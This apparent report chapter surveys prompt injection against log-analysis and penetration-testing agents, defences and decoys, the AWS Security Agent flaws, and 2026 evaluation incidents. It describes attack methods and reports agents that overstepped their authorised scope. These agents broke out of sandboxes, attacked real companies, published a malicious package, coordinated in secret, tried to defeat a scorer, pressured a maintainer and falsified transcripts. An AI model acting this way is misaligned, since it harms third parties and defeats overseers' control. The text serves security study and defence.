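In the log-injection experiment, a successful attack could only mislead an analyst. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults and could also run commands. The test software intercepted the commands so they did no damage. Shah ran 32 attacks five times each against eight models and counted how often the first dangerous command a model issued was exactly the one planted in the log.

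The rate was 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, 53.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since replaced these, but the spread shows that the choice of model can matter a great deal. The wording of the attack mattered too. GPT-4o resisted one obvious override in all five trials, but in another five out of five it followed an instruction that cited a made-up company procedure, rather than a person, as its authority.

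When Shah told the agents to report their findings without making any fixes, the rate fell below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran the planted command in 30% of trials. An agent that only needs to investigate loses little by being given this instruction. Removing the tools that make changes would be safer, since it doesn't rely on the model obeying the instruction.

Noticing an attack didn't always prevent harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the embedded instruction in 71.9% of trials and never ran the planted command, but in 19.4% of trials it issued some other command that Shah classed as dangerous. It issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless logs, which suggests that the hostile text affected its investigation. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

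The security company Tenet demonstrated a more serious outcome at DEF CON in August 2026, under the name Ghostjacking. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that a Cloudflare firewall correctly blocked a hostile request and recorded it word for word. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the request, the agent followed the instructions logged with it, pointed the organisation's domain name at the attacker, and then reported the problem as resolved. Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code.

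Claude Code runs on Anthropic's models, and Shah found low rates for two of them. The results may differ because Tenet was demonstrating one attack, while Shah averaged over many that weren't tuned to a particular model. In a separate lab test, Tenet had one AI agent develop an attack on another, using each refusal to find wording that the target would accept. Pandey and Bhujang's experiment didn't include an adaptive attacker like this. Tenet sells protection against such attacks and ten trials are few, but even a much lower success rate would be alarming when one success can redirect a company's web traffic and email.

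*“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Tenet's advice includes blocking an agent's outbound network access by default and requiring a person to approve every command. The approval step would matter most in the Cloudflare case, because the agent already had permission to change the domain settings.

### Keeping track of who wrote each field

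One way to protect the model is to screen log entries before it reads them. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) added a model that checks whether an entry merely describes an attack or also contains instructions. With this check, the system caught 94.5% of 200 hostile entries, up from 25% for the same model without the added protection, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary entries. The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, which is tolerable for an investigation but too slow for approving logins.

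These figures may not apply to entries that claim false authority, because Koutidis and colleagues built their hostile entries from public collections of harmful requests, not from forged approvals. On Shah's more realistic entries, Microsoft's cloud filter caught one of 32 and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same instructions outside the log format. Entries that the screen blocks never reach the main model, so the pipeline has to record them as not analysed and pass them to a person, as it must after a malware scanner's refusal.

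Pandey and Bhujang recommend preserving field provenance, a record of where each field's contents came from, through to the analyst's screen. In a web log, the server writes the time and the response code, while the visitor's software supplies the user agent. An interface that kept this distinction could copy the source address directly from the log into a summary, which would have prevented the false addresses in LevelBlue's demonstration. Separating untrusted text from the model that makes decisions would give stronger protection, but requires a different architecture.

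They also want the model to cite specific fields to support any benign verdict. Ordinary software could then reject a verdict based on a field the attacker wrote, such as a user agent containing a claim that the security team has approved the request. This check would miss cases where text in one field influences the model but the model cites another. For remediation, Pandey and Bhujang would let the model recommend inaction only if software can check the evidence for it.

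Security teams can treat the model's output on severe alerts as advice and leave the decision to a person. Most alerts are not severe, so this limits the extra work for analysts, but the protection depends on how severity is set. A forged approval in the log can't lower a rating set by fixed detection rules. If the model sets the rating instead, an attacker can try to get a low one, and the alert may never reach an analyst.

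## Penetration-testing agents misled by what they read

The Ghostjacking attacker had to get a sentence into a log and wait for an analyst to ask an agent about it. An attacker targeting a penetration-testing agent doesn't need to wait for an analyst's question, because the agent's job is to connect to systems that other people control, read whatever they return and act on it.

### How a testing agent works

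Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, describe penetration testing by an AI agent as a loop in which the agent reads each response to decide what to do next. It might scan a machine, find a web server, request the front page, see a mention of a backup folder and open that folder. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal or runs out of steps or time.

Whoever controls the target writes much of the text on which a penetration-testing agent bases its next command. In February 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, described a commercial agent of this kind, called Security Agent. It starts with scans and a fixed list of exploratory tasks, then creates new tasks based on the results. This helps it find flaws that a fixed checklist would miss, but it also lets the target's contents shape the test.

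A hijacked testing agent can do far more damage than a hijacked triage agent, which usually produces a wrong verdict. The testing agent has a shell, attack tools, passwords the client supplied for the test, and the keys to a paid model account. It may also store details of earlier clients' weaknesses. Telling it to be careful doesn't help much, since a good tester is supposed to follow up strange files, encoded text and stray passwords.

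The sandbox is often weak too. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 popular open-source agents. Most have an orchestrator, which runs the model and keeps the keys and records, and a worker, which carries out the commands. The worker usually runs in a container, a lightweight kind of sandbox. Port scanners and similar tools need low-level network access that containers normally block, so developers loosen the container's restrictions. Three of the 12 had no sandbox.

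### Servers that attack the tester

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, measured how often a hostile server could take over the agent testing it. They used CAI, an open-source framework from Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics. Rynning, who works at Oracle, had found and reported the flaw.

In their main example, a CAI agent tested a web server that the researchers controlled. The server's first reply was ordinary, but the next page it sent contained an instruction presented as evidence of a vulnerability. The agent reported finding a flaw, decoded a disguised command and prepared to run it. The researchers intercepted the command because it would have given the server's owner a shell on the tester's machine. The sequence took less than 20 seconds.

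CAI had already marked the page as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the model took the marking as a sign that the content was trustworthy, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

They tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded. The paper also reports a 100% success rate, which counts each variant that worked at least once. The variants differed mainly in how they disguised the command. Plain versions worked in all 20 attempts, while a version hidden in comments worked in seven out of ten. By contrast, Pandey and Bhujang's blunt overrides never got a malicious log entry classified as benign. The two studies probably used different models, but the task may also matter, because commands are normal on a vulnerable server and a penetration-testing agent is instructed to exploit what it finds.

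The researchers then added four layers of defence:

- A container isolates the agent from the rest of the tester's machine.
- A filter checks web responses for known attack patterns and labels what remains as external data.
- Another check stops the agent from saving scripts that contain disguised commands.
- Further checks, some of which use a language model, screen what goes into the agent and which commands come out.

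With these in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, and the average delay was about 12 milliseconds. But the researchers only replayed attacks they already knew, and some of the filter's rules look for phrases from those attacks. The result shows that the defence recognises familiar attacks, which is useful, but it is little evidence of how the defence would handle an attacker who rewrites the text after a failure. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning themselves call the protection fragile. They also report a false-positive rate below 0.1% without describing the harmless pages used to measure it.

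In 2026, Pasquini and colleagues attacked several agents, including CAI with its optional guardrails switched on, and took control of CAI's worker. Their attack contained no embedded instruction. The target offered a program that seemed necessary for opening some interesting files, and the program did open them. It was dangerous because of a programming flaw of the kind that honest developers also introduce, so an agent that inspected it found nothing recognisably malicious.

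They rebuilt ten of the agents in a common test program and ran each with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, against three such targets. The agent ran the hostile program in 176 of 180 runs (97.8%). In the other four, the model refused to begin the penetration test. Every agent that started work was therefore compromised, even though its instructions said the environment was untrusted.

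The researchers ran each combination only once, and they work for Cracken, which sells a security-testing platform. Newer models may be more suspicious. Still, the attack worked on models from six developers, and an injection detector would have had nothing to detect. Once inside the worker, the researchers could reach secrets such as model keys in 11 of the 12 agents, and in 10 they could escape to the operator's computer or its network.

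### Defenders who set traps for agents

Defenders can use the same weakness to protect a network from hostile agents. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* introduced Mantis, a program that runs fake services, such as a file server that lets anyone log in, beside the real ones. When a visitor exploits a decoy, Mantis adds an instruction to the reply in a form that terminals and browsers hide from human readers.

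Defenders can use Mantis passively or actively. The passive defense is meant to send the agent into an endless tree of fake folders with tempting names, where it wastes time and money. The agents in the experiments never turned back. The active defense is meant to get the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

The 2024 paper reports a success rate of over 95%. The tests used one agent program, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and three practice machines rated "very easy". The easy machines were a deliberate choice, since an agent that can break in quickly may succeed before it meets a decoy. The paper also acknowledges that hacking back raises legal and ethical problems.

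Pasquini and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the sort of prompt injection Mantis uses is mostly ineffective against modern models, which reliably recognise it. They have released a newer defensive tool, BlackSea, based on the deceptive approach they used against the 12 agents.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) had already moved away from embedded instructions, with only one of its 15 techniques requiring prompt injection. Some techniques hide a weakness, for instance with a false log entry reporting that all known flaws have been fixed. Others reveal the agent's presence, for instance with a password containing unusual characters that a model copies differently than a person would. A third group stalls the agent, for example with files that refer to each other in a circle. One technique puts a question about explosives in a login message so that the model refuses to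 continue, and Hades used the same trick against defenders.

The researchers tested the approach on 11 CTF machines with PentestGPT, an agent program running on GPT-4o. It made three attempts on each machine without the defence and three with the defence, which consisted of ten planted items. It never broke in with the defence in place, but it also failed without the defence on four of the machines, so only the other seven test whether the defence works. Adding prompt injection made a few of the techniques more effective but generally weakened them, because the models detected it and treated the material as suspicious.

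Unlike the CAI experiment, this one included opponents who knew about the defence. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave the agent warnings, filters and extra training, then measured how many planted items still worked and how many harmless items the agent wrongly avoided:

| Change to the agent | Planted items that still worked | Harmless items wrongly avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | not measured |
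| Excerpts from the paper added to the prompt | 78.1% | 8.8% |
| Simple text classifier | 70.4% | 5.8% |
| Larger trained classifier | 5.0% | 66.1% |
| System prompt describing the defence | 1.0% | 94.1% |
| Extra training on examples | 10.7% | 49.2% |
| Majority vote of several methods | 14.2% | 25.1% |

The agents that avoided most traps also ignored many real leads. The system prompt stopped nearly all the traps from working, but only because the agent rejected almost everything it read. The majority vote was the best compromise. Even so, if each trap had an independent 14.2% chance of working, an agent that met ten of them would fall for at least one about 78% of the time (1 − 0.858¹⁰).

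These figures come from GPT-4o, an old model, and a current one might tell traps from real leads more accurately. The 2026 results against the 12 agents suggest the problem remains, though they cover only one type of trap.

Decoys now attract real hostile agents. In *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*, 林 (2026) reported in December that an AI agent had carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes on an AWS decoy server. It recognised a credential-stealing tool on the server and began testing it within ten seconds. It also tried five methods of moving data out, switching when one failed. At that speed, a trap that delays an agent by even a few minutes could give human defenders time to respond.

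### When the tester has permission

Authorised testers exploit weaknesses just as attackers do, so exploiting a decoy doesn't show whether a visitor has permission. Mantis still treats this as a sign of malicious intent and waits for it before responding.

The least visible harm is a falsely reassuring report. If the agent believes a planted note saying that all flaws have been fixed, it may stop looking and tell the client that it found nothing, though a human intruder might ignore the note. The client would then believe that it had paid for a test of its network, when the test had only measured how well the decoys fool one particular agent.

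Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also describe a planted message telling an employee that nobody may run penetration tests on the machine. The model stopped the attack because it lacked authorisation. Stopping is good behaviour if the agent is working for a criminal. An authorised agent shouldn't let a message from the target override its contract, but it shouldn't ignore the message either, since the machine might be outside the agreed scope. It should pause and ask the person in charge. If the test stops there, the report should list the machine as untested.

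A defence that strikes back is more dangerous because it could take over the computer of an innocent testing company, along with the records of its other clients. The client can avoid this by switching off active countermeasures during the test. It can also tell the testers where the decoys are, although then the test won't show whether the decoys work.

Making the agent more suspicious hurts testers too, because an agent that wrongly avoids a quarter of harmless leads will miss some real weaknesses. But Ayzenshteyn and colleagues assumed that nobody would step in when the agent got stuck. An authorised tester can ask a person about a doubtful lead, and that person can often settle it by phoning the client.

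The text may also come from someone other than the network's owner. *Counteroffensive AI*, the programme entry for a 2026 TROOPERS talk, describes planting references to fake login services in forum posts, support tickets and user profiles. Whoever plants them then only has to wait for someone to test the site. An agent that finds a reference during the test may try its passwords on the fake service, which reveals them to that person.

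Single sign-on, where one company handles logins for many others, makes this hard to prevent. To test the parts of a site behind such a login, an agent has to follow links to an outside domain and decide which outside domains are genuine. The entry gives no success rates. Its advice, which is easy to follow, is to give the agent accounts created only for the test and change their passwords immediately afterwards.

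### The AWS Security Agent case

AWS Security Agent tests web applications for customers, who must first prove that they own the sites. The researcher Richard Fan found five flaws in it and described four of them in *Pentesting a pentest agent* (March 2026). The fifth had not yet been fixed. The security newsletter tl;dr sec summarised the four in *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester*, and IANS covered the case in July 2026 in *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets*.

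The most serious flaw concerned the ownership check, for which AWS accepts three kinds of proof. A customer can add a record to the site's entry in DNS, the directory that translates domain names into network addresses, or put a token on the web server. For a test inside a private network, the customer can show that the domain name leads to a private address.

Fan used private DNS records, which apply only inside a customer's own cloud network. Fan got the service to accept other people's public websites as targets by exploiting the timing of the checks and how it treated unreachable sites.

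This differs from the attacks described so far because the agent's own user misused it, and nobody had to persuade the model of anything. The user named a target, ordinary software approved it, and the agent began testing it. The owners of those websites would have had little protection, and Fan concluded that they depend heavily on the vendor's safeguards.

The second flaw was a hijack of the kind Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning studied. Fan put commands into an application's debug messages, and the agent ran them, which gave Fan full control of the agent's sandbox. The sandbox had access to the software that manages containers on the host machine, and Fan used that access to reach the host and its cloud credentials. Pasquini and colleagues found the same kind of access in CAI and another agent, PentAGI, which they think defeats the purpose of having a sandbox.

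The third was unnecessary damage. AWS says in its documentation that it instructs the agent to use probes with minimal impact, such as reading a database's version number instead of deleting a table. Fan found that the agent sometimes tried commands that delete a table. An instruction makes such commands less likely, but a database account without permission to delete tables would stop them from working. AWS also recommends testing a pre-production copy of the application, which limits any loss.

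Finally, the agent put users' passwords in its reports without hiding them, so anyone who received a report could read them.

AWS doesn't appear to have replied to Fan publicly. According to its documentation, the network blocks requests to addresses outside the approved list, and AWS ends a customer's tests if it detects abuse. This block is a sound control, but it doesn't check whether the list is correct, and in this case a website that Fan didn't own could get onto the list.

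### Enforcing scope outside the model

The simplest way to set a scope is to write it in the agent's prompt. But the model reads the target's replies alongside that prompt, so a persuasive reply can undermine the rule. For example, a false claim that two companies share a server might convince the model that the second company is in scope.

Seven of the 12 agents in the 2026 study had stronger guardrails than that. One of them, RedAmon, has a list of about 150 forbidden domains, including those of governments and banks. It also uses a language model to check whether each proposed action is in scope. Pasquini and colleagues got past the guardrails in all seven.

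The main reason each time was that the software checked the command the model proposed but not the traffic the worker then sent. It might block a command that named a forbidden domain, yet allow the agent to run a script containing the same command. An attacker who already controlled the worker could bypass the check entirely, and the orchestrator's screen would show nothing unusual.

Their solution is an egress proxy, a separate program that carries all the worker's network traffic and blocks connections to addresses outside the scope. The list of in-scope addresses is stored where neither the model nor the worker can change it, and only the user can approve an addition. If a hostile page convinces the agent to attack another company, the model proposes the command and the worker runs it, but the proxy blocks the connection.

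Pasquini and Bazyli, in *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, reduce this to the rule "Never let the LLM decide when to enforce a policy". They illustrate it with a coding agent that could choose whether to run a program inside its sandbox. The sandbox worked properly, but a hostile program reported a false error, and the agent attributed the error to the sandbox and ran the program again outside it.

The AWS case adds a second requirement, since the ownership check there was already outside the model. The check must examine the system the agent will actually contact, and its result must remain true while the test runs. IANS recommends confirming ownership again before every target and action, and stopping if DNS records or redirects lead somewhere new. It also recommends human approval for high-impact steps and a way to shut the agent down in an emergency.

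A proxy controls only where traffic goes, so it can't stop a hijacked agent from wrecking a server that is in scope. Single sign-on also complicates the list. TROOPERS argues that lists of approved login services fail when a company uses custom or undocumented ones, and that asking a person defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. The second objection seems overstated. A client can name its login services before the test begins, and an occasional question about a new one does much less harm than a stolen password.

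The proxy would also restrain agents that leave an exercise without anyone misleading them, because it blocks a connection regardless of why the agent attempted it.

### Borrowed exploits, write-ups and skill files

Testers get much of their material from other people, including exploit examples, published write-ups, and skill files, which are written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Limiting which systems an agent may contact doesn't make this material safe, because the material enters the agent's working environment before the agent contacts the target.

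Pasquini and colleagues planted programs that resemble booby-trapped exploit examples, except that the agents got them from the target instead of a public site. The agents usually inspected the program before running it and still ran it, so inspection by the model is weak protection against hidden flaws in borrowed code. Agents seem unlikely to be more careful with code from a well-known site than with code from a machine they were attacking.

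An attack on the agent can also reach its user. A testing agent often writes a small program that demonstrates a weakness so the client can confirm it. An attacker who has taken over the worker could add hostile code to that program, which the client would then run on a trusted machine. To reduce this risk, Pasquini and colleagues recommend sending all files out of the worker through a single channel, where software or a person can inspect them.

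They demonstrated a skill-file attack on RedAmon. After taking control of its worker, they could add their own skill to its database. RedAmon switches new skills on by default and shows their descriptions to the model with every user request. When a request seems to match a skill, RedAmon adds the skill's full text to the model's instructions. The hostile skill would survive restarts and a complete rebuild of the containers, so one test of a hostile server could influence tests for later clients.

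This demonstration covered one tool and included no success rate, and RedAmon had other weaknesses that gave an attacker more reliable control. But skill files are an unusually good place for an attacker to embed instructions. The agent is supposed to follow these files, so training a model to ignore commands in data doesn't clearly apply.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a person approve each new skill, which is practical because agents rarely create them. They doubt this would work for an agent's memory, the notes it keeps between sessions, because agents write those too often, so they advise sharing as little memory as possible between tests. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog proposes treating outside skills like open-source packages, by recording their versions and origins and scanning them for malicious content. JFrog sells a registry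 for this purpose, but the comparison is still reasonable. However, the Hades packages showed that a familiar name and a valid account don't guarantee that a new version is safe.

Nobody appears to have published a study measuring how poisoned CTF write-ups affect agents. The closest evidence suggests that a current model would often notice an explicit command to ignore its task, but might have more trouble spotting a harmful step in an otherwise sensible solution. Until someone measures this, it is safest to test any borrowed method in a disposable worker that holds no real passwords and can reach only the systems in scope.

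## Hacking exercises in which AI agents reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during hacking exercises, although nobody had planted text to mislead them. Before releasing a model, developers run such exercises to find out how well it can hack, and they usually switch off the safety classifiers, which would otherwise block the work. Between 21 July and 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had gone beyond an exercise. Anthropic's test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment through an unknown flaw, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

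### What the sandbox has to limit

An agent in a sandbox for offensive work has the task of breaking into other machines, so it may well try any route the designers overlooked. Restricting network access matters most, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for outside testers under which the sandbox may normally connect only to the service that runs the model. Checking the agent's own machine isn't enough, because Anthropic found that one agent had reached the internet through its practice targets, which were online although the agent had been told they weren't.

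An agent can use any credential inside its sandbox, so Anthropic's rules keep the keys to the model service outside it. Shared credentials can also let agents communicate across sandboxes. OpenAI gave agents in separate sandboxes the same login for an internal package service and reports that they used it to leave notes for one another.

Agents need a package registry to install software. Using a public one such as PyPI would connect them to the internet, where they could publish packages as well as download them. An internal copy is safer, but the server that holds it usually needs internet access to fetch new packages, so a flaw in that server can give agents a way to reach the internet.

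Running time matters because an agent often leaves the exercise only after the intended solution has failed. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The parts of an exercise also need matching time limits. In one run, the target shut down after 24 hours, as designed, but the agent kept running and searched for it.

Anthropic's prompts falsely told agents that they had no internet access and didn't list the systems in scope. A false claim like this gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic's rules now call for prompts to give an instruction instead, such as "You should not access the internet." The rules also call for a network block, which enforces the limit even if the agent disobeys.

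### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review that began after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic went through 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment built by a partner company, Irregular. Machines in the exercises were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had noticed the break-ins, nor had the two victims that Anthropic had reached by publication.

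The six runs involved three models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked the same company in four runs, a real business that happened to share a name with the exercise's fictional target. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the practice target without success, then found the real company's website. It recognised the site as real and attacked it anyway, downloading user records and deleting an account. The model wrote in its reasoning that a site with the right name that was reachable from the exercise must be part of the exercise.

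In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that tested this explanation. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original run, sometimes after editing what it had seen. It acted against the real site in about 69% of unedited replays, and in about 67% when a registration record showed that the business was years old. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero. This model had assumed permission without checking, and was not confused about whether the company existed. When researchers asked who had granted it permission, it acknowledged every time that it had none.

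The newest of the three models, an internal research model, lost its target in the 24-hour shutdown. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems, which it mistook for another player's target. Much later it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

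Anthropic first saw this as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better. The replays made that seem less likely, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. It behaved much better when researchers added a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The model used the command in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone.

Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The first search had missed a group of runs with internet access. The incident happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times. It then broke into another organisation's machine, collected more credentials and read one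 person's personal information. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

A working way to quit the task would probably have prevented both this incident and the one involving the research model. It takes little effort to provide, although a model might also use it to avoid tasks that are merely hard.

### A malicious package on PyPI

The remaining run involved Claude Mythos 5, which had to break into a made-up company. Within about 30 actions it found credentials that gave it access to the real internet. It also found the company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. Anyone who published a package under that name could expect the company's machines to install it. Anthropic considers it plausible, though not certain, that the exercise's designers intended this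 solution, which would have harmed nobody if the registry had been simulated.

The model wrote in its reasoning that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups resembled the real internet, and that publishing there for real would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates and because the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct. A model's training data ends months before anyone uses the model, so a surprisingly late date is not evidence of a simulation.

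The model spent most of the run's roughly 1,880 actions opening a PyPI account. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it tried to get money to pay for a number. When this failed, it found an email service that PyPI accepted. It then published three versions of the malicious package, which stayed public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it.

By then, 15 real systems had installed the malicious package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked credentials to the model, which used them to enter that company's live database. The model hadn't known the company existed when it published the package. In its reasoning, it described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise, and it was preparing another malicious package when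 the session ran out of time.

### Running hostile samples without losing credentials

The scanner was right to run the package, since dynamic analysis requires it, but the program should not have been able to reach anything worth stealing. Anthropic thinks the company's system treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. But installing a Python package can run its author's code, so a security team has to treat installation as running a hostile sample, even if it only wants to look at the files.

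Anthropic reports stolen credentials from only one of the 15 systems. It doesn't explain why the other 14 fared better, but an attacker can get little from a scanner that holds no useful credentials or can't send them anywhere.

A security team can run each sample on a machine that has no keys to databases, cloud accounts or source code, and wipe that machine afterwards. A separate program outside the machine can collect the results. If the scanner has to report its own results, it needs a key that permits only reporting. Blocking outgoing traffic also helps, but some malware does nothing until it has contacted its operator, so a complete block can hide the behaviour the team wants to see. Analysts often use a simulated internet as a compromise.

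A triage agent with a shell needs the same precautions, because a sample running on its machine could read the agent's model key and the team's case files.

### OpenAI's agents break through an enforced boundary

In Anthropic's incidents, nothing separated the agents from the internet, whereas OpenAI's sandbox blocked direct internet access and let agents install software only through an internal package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get online. They then used exposed credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face was already investigating the intrusion with its own AI models when OpenAI made contact, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first disclosure.

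The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board inside the package service.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents could already work out the answers to their tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test lacked the check the agents were trying to get around, so the attack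 could not have improved their scores.

Some agents recognised that they had left the exercise. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on to get a solution. Another hesitated to run code there until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the second took as authorisation. The forged approvals in Pandey and Bhujang's security logs worked in much the same way. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

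Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. That was far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. But the broad picture doesn't depend on a few transcripts, because the researchers also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

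OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but according to the OpenAI technical report, they advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. They repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were online again the next day. OpenAI detected the later activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. An enforced boundary is much stronger than a prompt instruction, but it can also fail, and then someone has to notice and have the authority to end the test.

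### An open connection on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access to let them download tools and to match the access a capable human attacker would have. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

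By these counts, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Anthropic's much lower figure, six runs out of 141,006, is not directly comparable, because AISI included failed attempts in one difficult exercise with an open connection, while Anthropic counted actual break-ins across a large number of exercises.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also planted prompt injections where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. In another case, a member of the public suspected that a file was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment built for such code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

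Some prompts were faulty and led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no solution within its scope. This can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, since earlier experience with trained models had given it no clear reason to. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran, but AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

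### Faulty environments or faulty models?

In July, Anthropic judged its first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. There is a good case for this, since a closed network would have prevented all three. The prompts also contained a false claim, set no scope and told the model to attack something. And because practice networks often include realistic details, a real-looking company isn't clear proof that an agent has left the exercise.

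The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to the supply chain for such tests, because one partner had built all four exercises. That helps explain how Claude got online, but not what it did afterwards. OpenAI and AISI also saw agents attack outsiders from environments the two organizations ran themselves.

A false belief that the target was simulated can't explain the actions of Opus 4.7, which had identified the company as real, or of the OpenAI agents that described their own attack as unauthorised. Mythos 5 is harder to judge because its reasoning repeatedly raised the idea of a simulation. To test whether the evidence was ambiguous, Anthropic showed the outputs from the package incident one at a time to fresh copies of the model. These copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems, whereas the original reasoning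 had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of actions.

The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to the package. When they added evidence that the registry was real, the share of replays in which the model said so rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about the same rate as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload in 22% of replays. If the model had gone ahead mainly because it falsely believed the registry wasn't real, the weaker evidence should have made more difference.

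By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. It also concedes that it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. The replays have weaknesses, since they start from a transcript that may already contain harmful actions, which the model may then continue. The September assessment still fits the evidence better, because the open connection explains how the agents reached real systems but not why several of them carried on when they had enough information to stop.

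A clearer prompt would have helped, but its effect might not have lasted. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before a harmful action, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays, but it stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. In a run of nearly 2,000 actions, a scope stated at the start may have little effect by the end. This is a strong reason to enforce the scope in the network, as Pasquini and colleagues recommend for penetration-testing agents.

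Newer models do better, although it is unclear how much. In a simulated version of the exercise with no solution in scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. If it comes from awareness, the lower rates may not carry over to a real network.

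### What the testers have changed

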